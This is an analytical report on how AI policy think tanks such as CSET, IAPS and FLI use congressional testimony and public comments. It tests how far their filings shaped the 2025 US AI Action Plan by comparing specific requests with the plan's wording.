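# Congressional testimony and public comments by AI policy think tanks: how they are used and how much they shape policy

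## How testimony and requests for comment work

Think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States have two formal ways to present their views on artificial intelligence to the federal government. One is the congressional hearing, where a witness submits a statement (written testimony) and answers questions from committee members. The other is the request for information (RFI), a government notice that asks the public for facts or ideas, usually before anyone has drafted a rule or plan. A written response to an RFI is called a comment. Both channels produce public documents, which organizations that work on AI policy often cite as evidence of their impact. A filing may have changed what officials did, or it may only have matched what they already planned, and telling which happened takes some knowledge of the procedures.

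The organizations that use these channels differ in size, funding and purpose. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker that gives away much of the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. CSET mainly does research, and it lists expert testimony among the forms its analysis takes, alongside reports, graphics and translations (CSET, 2026). RAND, a much older and larger nonprofit research institute, earns most of its income from US government contracts, though philanthropists pay for part of its AI work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a small think tank that relies on philanthropic grants and turns its research into recommendations for officials. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the campaigning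 group of the four. It organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and much of its money comes from a cryptocurrency donation that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network, made in 2021.

### From the invitation to the published record

Witnesses can testify before a congressional committee only if it invites them. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them first, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Majority staff have more say over who testifies because the chair, who belongs to the majority party, usually sends the invitations. In both chambers, the minority can call its own witnesses on at least one day if most of its committee members ask the chair before the hearing ends, though the Senate exempts its Appropriations Committee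 from this rule. Senators rarely invoke this right because the two parties usually agree on the witness list informally. Some House committees consider the right satisfied once the chair lets the minority call a single witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). A think tank that wants to testify therefore needs support from someone on the majority or minority side.

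Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they don't have to. Some invite only witnesses with a particular point of view, and the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) adds that a committee may arrange testimony so that it "communicates the intent of the committee". If staff chose a witness because they liked her position, her testimony may have had little effect on a later bill that takes the same position.

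The chair's letter gives the subject, date and place, and often a staff contact. Staff sometimes meet the witness beforehand to answer questions and go over procedure. In the Senate, the witness must normally submit written testimony at least a day ahead, and individual committees usually want it 24 to 72 hours ahead. They seldom limit its length, so detailed recommendations tend to go there. The oral statement summarizes the written testimony, typically in about five minutes. Members then ask questions, generally alternating between the parties. In the House each member gets five minutes per witness, while Senate committees set their own limits. Staff often draft the members' questions, according to a second Congressional Research Service guide (2026), also titled *Senate Committee Hearings*.

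After the hearing, senators often send further questions in writing, which the witness can answer at more length than five minutes allowed. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open hearing within 21 business days. They usually also publish the hearing with the written statements and follow-up answers, and they may add letters and testimony from people who never appeared. An organization that wasn't invited to testify can still get its text into the record if the committee agrees to print it.

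The House's Truth in Testimony rule also requires witnesses from outside government to submit a curriculum vitae and disclose certain funding. They must list any federal grants, federal contracts, or foreign government money related to the hearing's subject that they or the entity they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also disclose whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director or adviser, of any organization with an interest in that subject. They don't have to list grants from private foundations, so the forms would show RAND's federal contracts on a topic but usually not the philanthropic funding behind CSET or IAPS.

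The disclosure rule has had other gaps. In *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reviewed forms from three House committees for 2016 to 2018, when an older version of the rule was in force. About 77 percent of the Armed Services Committee's nongovernmental witnesses had no publicly available form. The House Rules Committee also told the group that experts invited to testify in an individual capacity did not have to disclose their employers' funding. The Senate had no comparable rule at the time.

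### From the notice to the plan

A federal agency opens an RFI by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The most important RFI for this report concerned the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released on July 23, 2025. The plan recommends actions to federal agencies but does not bind them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the drafting, and a coordinating office attached to the National Science Foundation ran the RFI on its behalf. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared on February 6 and gave the public until March 15 to respond. Anyone could submit one response of up to 15 pages on any AI policy topic, from chips and energy to export controls.

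Each comment had to include a statement allowing the government to reuse its contents "without attribution". Drafters could therefore copy a whole paragraph without crediting its source, so the lack of a credit in the finished plan is not evidence against influence. The same coordinating office later asked for ideas for a federal AI research strategy and said it would also consider the Action Plan responses (NITRD, 2025).

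Both the executive branch and members of Congress request comments. IAPS lists responses to OSTP, the Defense Department, two Commerce Department agencies, and two senators who wanted ideas for speeding up American science.

Notice-and-comment rulemaking also collects written comments by a deadline, but it is governed by a statute. The *Administrative Procedure Act* generally requires an agency that wants to issue a binding rule to publish its proposal, or at least a description of the issues, and let interested people submit "written data, views, or arguments". The agency must consider these submissions and issue, with the final rule, a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts have interpreted the act to require agencies to respond to significant comments, as the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). A court can strike down a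 rule if the agency ignored a serious objection.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington nonprofit, seems to have carried that duty over to the Action Plan. In *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, CAIDP told commenters that the agency might disagree but that "you are entitled to a 'reasoned response' to your recommendations". This is legally wrong, because OSTP was gathering ideas for a plan and had not proposed a rule. Even a finished policy document of this kind would normally be exempt from the procedure, because the statute excludes "general statements of policy". In the February notice, officials promised only to take comments "into consideration".

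OSTP's next big AI request, *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked the public to name federal regulations that hinder AI and stated that "OSTP will not respond to individual submissions". The February notice had no such sentence, but that omission did not require OSTP to reply.

The center's advice is more convincing as a view of how officials should behave. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, takes a similar view in *Public Engagement in Rulemaking*. It treats RFIs as a supplement to notice and comment and urges agencies to show "a sincere desire to learn" from participants. That is a recommendation, so a disappointed commenter cannot sue an agency for ignoring it.

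In a rulemaking, the agency must publish an explanation of its decision, which often describes the objections it accepted and what it changed. Researchers can study influence by comparing the proposed rule, the comments, the agency's answers and the final rule. An agency has no such duty after an RFI, so the public record may consist of a notice, the comments and a finished document, with no earlier draft and no account of whose comments persuaded the agency.

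### Why lobbying law favors both channels

Two bodies of federal law govern lobbying, and both are lenient toward testimony and comments. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbyists, or the organizations that employ them, to register with Congress. Under the U.S. Code, a "lobbying contact" triggers this requirement. The text on govinfo, the government's online library of laws, excludes from that term testimony before a committee and statements submitted for a hearing's public record. It also excludes answers to a Federal Register notice, provided they go to the official named in the notice. Emailing the same comment to another White House official would not meet that condition.

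Tax law matters more to charities, because those that can receive tax-deductible gifts may lobby only within limits. Many choose a test that caps their lobbying spending at an amount that rises with the charity's budget, up to $1 million a year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* defines lobbying for these charities. A message to a legislator or a legislator's staff is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. "Specific legislation" includes both bills before Congress and definite proposals that nobody has introduced yet. A paper about a state's environmental problems that takes no position on any such proposal is not lobbying, even if its publisher gives it to a state legislator.

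Executive agencies are not legislative bodies under this regulation. In one of its examples, a group sends a state agency a complete set of suggested rules for licensing day care providers, a week after the legislature passed the licensing statute, and the letter does not count as lobbying. A comment urging OSTP to put something in the Action Plan would ordinarily not count either, however strongly worded. The exception is a message to an official who may help formulate legislation, where the charity's principal purpose in sending it is to influence that legislation.

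In another worked example, an organization submits written testimony against a pending bill on its own initiative, and this does count as direct lobbying. Invited testimony can be exempt, because the regulation excludes technical advice that a committee or other governmental body has requested in writing. If an aide to a single senator writes to ask for more information, a reply that takes sides on a bill falls outside this exception. IAPS's response to the two senators could have had the same problem if it had endorsed a particular bill.

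Research organizations have a further exemption for "nonpartisan analysis, study or research". Such work may conclude that Congress should pass a bill, but it must present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. It also cannot go only to people on one side of the issue or directly urge readers to contact legislators.

Invited testimony and agency comments also appeal to donors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), money that a private foundation spends trying to influence legislation is a "taxable expenditure", with exceptions that include the one for technical advice. Foundations therefore have a reason to favor work that reaches decision-makers without counting as lobbying. By testifying or commenting, a charity can press a recommendation on officials, usually without using its lobbying allowance, and then show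 its funders the public record.

### Three levels of evidence

The conclusions the funders can draw from that record depend on the kind of evidence. Suppose an invented think tank, the Harbor Institute, answers a request for information on a national AI plan. Its comment makes twenty recommendations, including a federal register of AI accidents. Five months later, the administration publishes its plan, which calls for a register.

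The weakest evidence is an *activity count*, a measure of what the organization did. Harbor's annual report might list two testimonies, five comments and sixty briefings for congressional staff. A donor can learn from these numbers how active Harbor was, but not whether any official read the material or acted on it. The testimonies are slightly more informative than the comments, because a committee had to choose the witness, while anybody can answer an RFI.

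The register is a *match*, meaning a recommendation that appears both in a filing and in the later policy, whatever the reason. Harbor can fairly claim a match, but it could have come about in several ways. Officials might have read the same research as Harbor's analysts and wanted a register before they published the notice. Thirty other commenters might have proposed one. Harbor made nineteen other recommendations, and an organization that makes enough sensible recommendations will see some of them adopted. A fair count would include the recommendations that didn't make it into the policy, and would check how many of the plan's ideas also appear in the published work of groups that sent no comment.

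*Attribution*, the strongest claim, requires showing that the policy would have been different without the filing. Suppose that before Harbor commented, a well-informed observer thought the plan had an 80 percent chance of including a register. Even if the comment made the register certain, it raised the chance by only 20 percentage points. Harbor would deserve far more credit if the idea had looked hopeless beforehand.

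Sometimes an organization influences policy by means other than its filing. Harbor's director may have persuaded the drafters in a private meeting a month before the deadline, so that the comment only repeated what they had already accepted. Or a former Harbor analyst may have joined the White House staff and brought the idea along. In both cases Harbor could reasonably claim influence over the plan, but it would be a mistake for a study to credit the comment, and a donor who then paid for more comments might get very little for the money.

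Better evidence is possible in principle. An early draft without the register, followed by a later one with it, would narrow down when the change happened. A shared unusual detail would also help. If only Harbor had proposed that companies report accidents within 19 days, and the plan used the same figure, coincidence would be hard to believe, although the figure might have reached officials through a meeting instead of the comment. A drafter might also name the comment as the source, which is strong evidence if the drafter has no reason to flatter Harbor. A search for matches will still miss some influence. If officials dropped a bad idea because of Harbor's comment and had never made that idea public, the finished plan would contain no trace of it.

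## The 2025 AI Action Plan request: who wrote in and what the drafter used

The AI Action Plan left a better record than most documents that begin with a request for information. The government published the comments, several groups of researchers sorted them, and the official who wrote most of the plan later described how he had used them. But no early draft is public.

President Trump ordered the plan on January 23, 2025, and gave his advisers 180 days to produce it. His order set the goal of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI, so commenters had more room to argue about means than ends. OSTP issued its RFI on February 6 and took responses until March 15. The RFI's topics included data centers, chips, open-source development and government procurement, as the law firm Mintz (2025) noted. NITRD, the office that handled the responses, removed duplicates and submissions that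 did not answer the request, and the government posted the remaining 10,068 on April 24. Until then, outsiders could read only the comments that submitters had chosen to release. The plan came out on July 23.

### Who wrote in

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington science and technology policy think tank, had sorted the responses by the end of April. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent 9,313 of them, or about 93 percent. Around 95 percent of these comments dealt with AI and copyright, and many commenters worried about the effect on artists. About 40 percent of the individuals wrote anonymously or under an obvious pseudonym. IFP judged over 90 percent of the individual submissions to be extremely short, negative and without substance.

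The White House press release about the comments left out copyright, the subject of most of the responses. It listed chip manufacturing, supply chains, model development, workforce training and scientific research as examples of topics in the comments. In the release, OSTP director Michael Kratsios said the "huge volume" of comments reflected Americans' deep interest in AI.

IFP then used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organizations, an average of between six and seven per organization. The total is approximate, because IFP did not report an error rate or explain how the software handled recommendations that appeared in both a comment's summary and its body. IFP also tagged each recommendation with one or more of 20 topics. Infrastructure came up in 1,129 recommendations, security in 721, evidence of AI's risks in 605, export controls in 194 and open-source AI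 in 156. Compared with other organizations, think tanks concentrated on security and export controls. The leading AI developers wrote more about infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and they avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

These counts help in judging whether a match between a submission and the plan suggests influence. A think tank that asked for faster data center permits, and later found them in the plan, was one of many that had asked. Far fewer recommendations dealt with export controls, so a match there is somewhat more informative. Even in that smaller group, though, IFP found several recurring requests, such as a bigger budget for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls. IFP put all the recommendations into a searchable database, so an organization can check whether anyone else proposed the same thing.

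A team at Harvard looked for broader outlooks instead of individual proposals. For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 responses closely and had a language model classify all 10,068 by type of institution and by "worldview", with six options that included accelerationist, safety advocate and national security hawk. Before the full run, the team compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which agreed on the type of institution about 99 percent of the time and on worldview about 85 percent. The team chose Gemini because it cost less and then refined its instructions, so the 85 percent figure describes an earlier version of the procedure. That figure also measures consistency more than accuracy, since two models can make the same mistake.

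The categories are also a problem. "Civil society" included JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo along with individuals, universities and think tanks, and it contained 9,318 of the 9,583 comments that the team kept. The results for this category mostly describe individuals. The team's model discarded only 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, while IFP had found no substance in more than 8,000. A short, angry comment from an illustrator could count as a policy opinion in one analysis and as insubstantial in the other.

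The close reading is more useful. Carvão and colleagues found that technology companies generally wanted American leadership and light regulation, and many wanted federal law to override state AI laws. The companies disagreed about much else. For example, Anthropic supported mandatory testing of AI systems for national security risks, while Meta opposed export controls on open models. But the 45 responses included 16 from large technology firms, only 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks, and none from CSET, RAND, IAPS or FLI. The paper came out in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it cannot measure anyone's influence on the plan.

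### The comments set against the plan

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made that comparison after the plan came out, using the 755 responses from organizations and academics rather than ordinary individuals. IAPP disclosed alongside Andrews's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* that it had submitted a comment itself.

IAPP found that the plan clearly reflected three popular themes from the comments: AI education and job training, investment in data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and business. None of these matches is strong evidence that the comments influenced the plan. On education and training, the plan cited two executive orders that Trump had already signed, and President Biden's order on AI had supported similar efforts. On data centers, the administration went further than the commenters had asked, partly by proposing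 to cut back environmental rules.

Other priorities seem to have come from inside the administration. Only a few organizations had made "woke AI" a priority, but the plan did, and Trump signed an executive order on it at the same time. The plan also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend AI money, and that officials review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden. IAPP thought the plan also went beyond the comments on chip manufacturing, export controls and military AI. A think tank that specializes in export controls therefore had fewer rivals for the credit, but its claim to influence is complicated because the administration already cared about the subject.

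The plan left out three common requests: copyright guidance, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. IAPP did not count how many organizations made each request or explain how it identified trends, so its comparison is an informed judgment.

The number of comments on a subject was a poor guide to what the plan would contain. The plan omitted copyright, even though nearly 9,000 people had written about it. Trump raised the issue in his speech announcing the plan, so officials had not overlooked it. He argued that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it holds back innovation, which is close to the opposite of what most of those people wanted. The plan also made "woke AI" a top priority, though few organizations had stressed it.

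*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible result using topic modeling, a statistical method that finds themes in large collections of text. It found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns with security, policies and development, and reflected individuals' concerns less. Shared topics don't show whether companies persuaded the drafters.

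Overlap between a comment and the plan does not prove that the comment influenced it. In the student paper *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, Dinesh concluded that Meta had probably shaped the plan's support for open-source AI because no other top AI company had discussed the issue. But Carvão and colleagues quote a passage about it from OpenAI's comment and report that IBM also argued for open models. Dinesh also wrongly assumed that OSTP was legally required to consider the comments. The paper's better example of possible influence is a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers, an unusually specific proposal that Dinesh found in both Meta's comment and the plan.

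### The drafter's account

Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, was the plan's main author. He discussed the comments in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview a few weeks after he left the government. Ball said that many of them had helped his thinking, but that their usefulness was "heavy-tailed", with some being extremely useful. His main example was electricity for data centers, on which some people had sent specific, actionable suggestions that brought him up to speed. Other commenters, including groups that represent dairy farmers, raised perspectives he would never have considered. He had wanted a section on agriculture, but he did not find enough proposals he felt sure about, and developing them would have taken time.

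Ball also described limits on what comments could do. He had done most of his research for the plan before his White House job, and he concluded that the White House was a bad place to develop new ideas. "You have to come in with ideas fully baked," he said. If so, a report that Ball read in 2024 may have influenced the plan more than the comment the same group filed in March 2025.

The timing also supports this. Ball recalled that by late April the draft was about 75 percent similar to the published plan. The comment period had closed in mid-March, so comments could have shaped most of the text during the roughly six weeks in between. Much of the writing was done before the public could read all the comments. IFP launched its database on April 29, probably too late to help with more than the remaining quarter.

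Ball spent the next two and a half months working with federal agencies. He sent each agency the passages that concerned it, and sometimes negotiated over wording or tried to win over the agency's leaders. White House offices saw the whole plan about a month before its release. Outside groups with contacts at an agency could also have won changes at this stage.

His description of the format may explain some of the omissions. The plan concentrated on steps agencies could take with their existing legal powers and budgets. A national privacy law needs Congress, so even thousands of requests for one would not have fitted the plan well. Commenters had a better chance if they named an agency and something it could already do.

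This account is one insider's recollection, and Ball was pleased with the document he was describing. The interviewer was a friend who works at IFP, which had made its own proposals on data centers. Ball did not name any commenter or identify any sentence he had changed because of a comment. His 75 percent figure was an offhand estimate, and he did not explain whether he meant the wording or the policies. Other officials may also have read the comments and drawn different lessons from them.

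Still, if Ball had only wanted to flatter the public, he probably wouldn't have added that he did most of his research beforehand. The interview is fairly good evidence that he learned something from some of the comments, but it doesn't show which ones, or whether the plan would have been different without them. It also describes another kind of influence, which a search for matching recommendations would miss. For example, Ball could have learned from a comment how power shortages delay data centers, then chosen a remedy that the comment didn't propose.

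### What studies of rulemaking suggest

Political scientists have better data on binding rules. Yackee and Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that businesses, but not other commenters, influenced the content of final rules, and that this influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of commenters. This is discouraging for think tanks, though the rules are now decades old and didn't concern AI.

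Later research is more mixed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several studies. In one survey, 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, which resembles Ball's preference for specifics. Another study, by Love, covered 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, which Love attributes to their need for a record that will stand up in court. An organization named in a final rule may therefore have had its recommendations rejected. Earlier work cited in the paper found that mass comment campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules.

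Tran and colleagues also analyzed 2,664 comments on AI, including responses to RFIs. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Yackee and Yackee's results suggest that evidence, which ought to be a strength of think tanks, may not be what counts most with officials. Citations are also a crude measure of evidence, since a power company that explains how long a grid connection takes may cite nothing and still be very useful to a drafter.

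Groups can also influence a policy after the comment period. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually reviews a major rule before it takes effect. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that lobbying was associated with changes to their text. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. The study concerns lobbying, not comments. The Action Plan went through a comparable stage when Ball took his draft around the agencies, and outsiders know little about who spoke to officials then.

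These findings may not apply to an RFI. In a rulemaking, companies that can afford lawyers probably have some leverage because they can threaten to sue if an objection is ignored. They could not make that threat over the Action Plan. An RFI also comes earlier, when officials may not have a draft yet and may be more willing to learn. But drafters who don't have to respond to comments can write what they already believed. The rulemaking studies don't show which effect is stronger.

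### How much of the plan agencies have carried out

Getting a recommendation into the plan did not guarantee that anyone would act on it. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the latest full count, audits public evidence as of August 27, 2026. It divides the plan into 103 recommendations, whereas Ball spoke of more than 90.

| Status on August 27, 2026 | Recommendations |
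|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

Agencies had thus completed or partly implemented 61 recommendations, or 59 percent. An agency could often meet the standard for completion just by issuing a document. Most of the evidence was items such as guidance, requests for information, funding offers and new programs. For instance, OSTP's September 2025 request for information about regulations that hinder AI counted as a start on the plan's promised regulatory review. Some of the work on the 33 unverifiable recommendations may be secret, so they are not necessarily failures.

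Progress was greatest where an agency could act alone. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published evaluations of several Chinese models, and federal buyers gained new ways to purchase AI systems. There were fewer results where the work depended on construction or on deals with other parties. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its AI export program but had not publicly named any priority export packages. Two data center projects had entered a fast-track permitting process, but the audit found no proof yet that permits were arriving sooner.

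Whitford and Dress (2026) argue in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security vulnerabilities has also departed from the plan. Some of the progress might have happened without the plan. The Department of Energy had identified 16 federal sites for possible data centers in April 2025, three months before the plan came out.

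## Three organizations' comments compared with the finished plan

IAPS, CSET and FLI each answered the February 2025 request. RAND does not seem to have done so, though its research reached the White House through at least one other organization's comment. IAPS asked for security standards for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, that would meet the top two levels of a scale developed by RAND. The plan later recommended new standards for military and intelligence data centers, which must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", roughly the level of protection at the top of RAND's scale. A study that looked only at each organization's own comment would miss this connection to RAND's research.

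IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) consists largely of tasks for named agencies. For example, the National Security Agency would develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the National Nuclear Security Administration would do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. These tasks suited the finished plan, which by Ball's account concentrated on what agencies could already do. CSET's comment covered more subjects, from apprenticeships to biosecurity, and drew on its published research. FLI wanted much more drastic measures. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, its chief government affairs officer, Van Beek (2025), called for a moratorium on AI systems that might escape human control.

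The table compares four requests from each organization with the plan's wording, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies. It includes both successes and failures, but too few requests to give a success rate.

| Organization | Request | Result | Wording in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Study the feasibility of verifying where AI chips are | Matched | "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" |
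| IAPS | Test advanced models for national security risks | Matched | "Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks" |
| IAPS | Reward people who report export violations | Absent | None |
| IAPS | Restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip | Absent | None |
| CSET | Support the release of open models | Matched | "create a supportive environment for open models" |
| CSET | Require federal agencies to report AI incidents | Partly matched | "encourage the responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information" |
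| CSET | Protect whistleblowers at AI companies | Absent | None |
| CSET | Avoid overusing the foreign direct product rule | Contradicted | "use tools such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule" |
| FLI | Pause work on AI that could escape human control | Absent | None |
| FLI | Require off-switches in all advanced AI systems | Absent | None |
| FLI | Control exports of the most dangerous models, including open ones | Contradicted | Release is "fundamentally up to the developer" |
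| FLI | Have the Labor Department track AI's effect on jobs, state by state | Partly matched | A research hub to "evaluate the impact of AI on the labor market" |

Some of these labels depend on how narrowly one reads the request. CSET wanted the United States to design export controls together with its allies, and the plan has a section on allied cooperation. But CSET also warned against overusing the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US government restrict goods made abroad with American technology, because it worried that foreign companies would respond by designing products without American components. The plan recommends using that rule, along with tariffs, when allies undercut American controls. It therefore matches CSET's general request to work with allies on export controls but contradicts its more specific advice about how to do it.

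CSET also appears to have had only partial success on open models. The plan supports them, but it lacks the measurable risk thresholds that CSET had asked the government to work on with industry to justify keeping a model closed. CSET also wanted mandatory reports when AI failed in sensitive government uses, with outside vendors notifying the agency within 24 hours of discovering a problem. The plan instead calls for agencies to prepare for AI incidents and encourages them to share information about vulnerabilities. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, later called the plan an ambitious foundation for managing AI risks but "a high-level blueprint".

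Similar wording can also make different proposals look the same. IAPS proposed an AI "Center of Excellence" inside NIST, the federal standards institute, to evaluate AI models. The plan also recommends AI "Centers of Excellence", but these would be sites around the country where companies and researchers could quickly try out AI tools. The plan gives much of the testing work IAPS described to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is the real counterpart to IAPS's proposal. IAPS had suggested that the government could create the center by restructuring the existing AI Safety Institute. The administration turned that institute into CAISI in June 2025, before the plan came out.

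Many other commenters also made the requests that succeeded. IFP devoted one section of its comment to testing American and foreign models for national security purposes, and another to research on AI reliability and security. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reviewed a selection of the comments and found that Anthropic and others wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute and strengthen its role in testing. Two other think tanks, like CSET, stressed the importance of American open models. Anthropic, like FLI, wanted the government to track AI's economic effects. The matches between these requests and the plan are therefore weak evidence of any one organization's influence.

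### Location verification

IAPS's strongest example is location verification, which checks where a chip is after it leaves the seller. US rules restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy chips in a third country and ship them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces these rules, has few ways to tell where the chips end up.

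IAPS asked for a feasibility study of "delay-based" location verification, in which a trusted server sends a message to a chip and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. The server measures how long the exchange takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and the exchange is a round trip, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometers away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network would also delay a chip in a permitted location. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and uses it elsewhere.

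Analysts with ties to IAPS had worked on the idea for more than a year before the plan. In January 2024, CNAS published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. In April 2024, IAPS published *Location Verification for AI Chips* by Asher Brass and Aarne. According to IAPS, Aarne later called it "the first full report on the idea". In its March 2025 comment, IAPS cited both papers and proposed that NIST work with industry on the feasibility study and that BIS start a pilot registry of chips.

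FLI asked for something similar on the same day, March 14, but it wanted a requirement instead of a study. Under Van Beek's proposal, chips that run the most dangerous models would need geolocation and would stop working if they detected they were outside approved areas. Just Security reported that Anthropic and CNAS also urged action against smuggling, and that most of the comments it reviewed called for a stronger BIS. By the time the plan came out in July, members of both parties had introduced the Chip Security Act in both chambers of Congress, which Aarne saw as a sign of congressional interest in location verification.

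Under the plan, the Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council were to explore location verification "in collaboration with industry". This is close to IAPS's proposal, which is also a cautious first step involving the chip companies. Both use the term "location verification", whereas FLI wrote of "geolocation and geofencing". The subject is also technical enough that officials probably relied on the few specialists in it.

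But the plan leaves out the most distinctive parts of IAPS's request. It doesn't mention delay-based methods or a chip registry, and it gives the job to different offices. It also refers to "existing" features, so the drafters may have been thinking of technology that chipmakers already had. Even without IAPS's comment, officials could have found the idea in the 2024 papers, FLI's comment or the bill. Ball did his research early, so the 2024 papers had a better chance than IAPS's comment of reaching him in time. There is good evidence that IAPS helped develop and publicize the idea, but much weaker evidence that its comment put the idea into the plan.

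The policy would also catch only some of the activity that worries officials. *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan*, a newsletter article, notes that someone could legally install a large cluster of chips in Malaysia and rent it to companies whose work the US government objects to. Location verification would not flag this, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be. IAPS had asked the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report their sales to Chinese customers, but the plan contains no restrictions on cloud services. Aarne also pointed out that BIS would need more money from Congress to act on what it learned about smuggling.

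IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports that the Chip Security Act incorporated the organization's research on location verification. This is plausible, because IAPS published on the subject early and spent much of 2025 briefing policymakers. But it is the organization's own account, and a statement from one of the bill's sponsors would be better evidence. Even if the claim is right, it shows influence only on a bill, which had not become law by the end of 2025.

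### The whistleblower program

IAPS also wanted BIS to reward people who reported export violations, funded by penalties on the violators. A warehouse worker or a sales manager might know about a smuggling operation long before BIS did. The plan left out this proposal, possibly because it focused on existing powers and BIS would probably need a new law to spend the penalties on rewards.

IAPS's proposed whistleblower program did better in Congress. IAPS says the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act incorporated it, though that bill, like the Chip Security Act, had not become law by the end of 2025. Looking only for matches in the Action Plan could therefore understate the organization's influence. A proposal that fails with one group of officials can find support among another, and an analyst who has already written it up for a comment can give it to a congressional office with little extra work.

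CSET and FLI also asked for whistleblower measures. CSET wanted a hotline for employees of AI companies, who might know that their employer had failed to report a dangerous capability. FLI's Van Beek wanted the White House to work with Congress on a program for reporting negligence or signs that people were losing control of an AI system. These proposals would do little to catch chip smugglers, so CSET and FLI should not be counted as supporters of the provision in the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act. The plan contains neither kind of program.

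### The H20 reversal

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier US export limits. In March 2025, IAPS asked BIS to restrict it. In April, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the chip in China. In July, shortly before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that officials had assured the company they would grant the licenses.

Someone looking for matches would therefore have counted this request as a success in May but a failure in August. Neither result would show whether IAPS had affected the decision. If IAPS did contribute to the April restriction, the benefit lasted about three months.

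The plan doesn't mention the H20, but it supports "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced AI computing, which sounds like IAPS's position. In IAPS's response to the plan, Aarne observed that officials had defended the reversal by arguing that Chinese companies should build on American technology, whereas the plan focused mainly on allies doing so. He thought this suggested disagreement within the administration and complained that the plan didn't make clear which chips the United States would sell to China.

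The plan matched IAPS's views on enforcement, but the administration was moving away from IAPS's position on which chips to control. This limits what IAPS can claim about export controls in general, since better enforcement matters less if the government is willing to license the chips that IAPS wants to keep out of China.

### How IAPS described its success

Days after the plan's release, IAPS's *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* listed six areas in which the plan had incorporated IAPS's priorities. IAPS attributed these recommendations to "its RFI response and other research". The claim is hard to test because "other research" could cover anything IAPS had published.

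Of the items on IAPS's list, location verification, research on AI security, and national security testing of AI models are clearly in its comment, but two others match less closely. IAPS listed the plan's proposed center for sharing information about AI security threats. That center would serve critical infrastructure such as power grids, whereas IAPS had proposed a pilot program for sharing cybersecurity information with AI developers. IAPS also listed the plan's measures on responding to AI incidents, but the plan omitted IAPS's named incident proposal, a council of experts called REACT that could meet quickly to assess a sudden AI threat.

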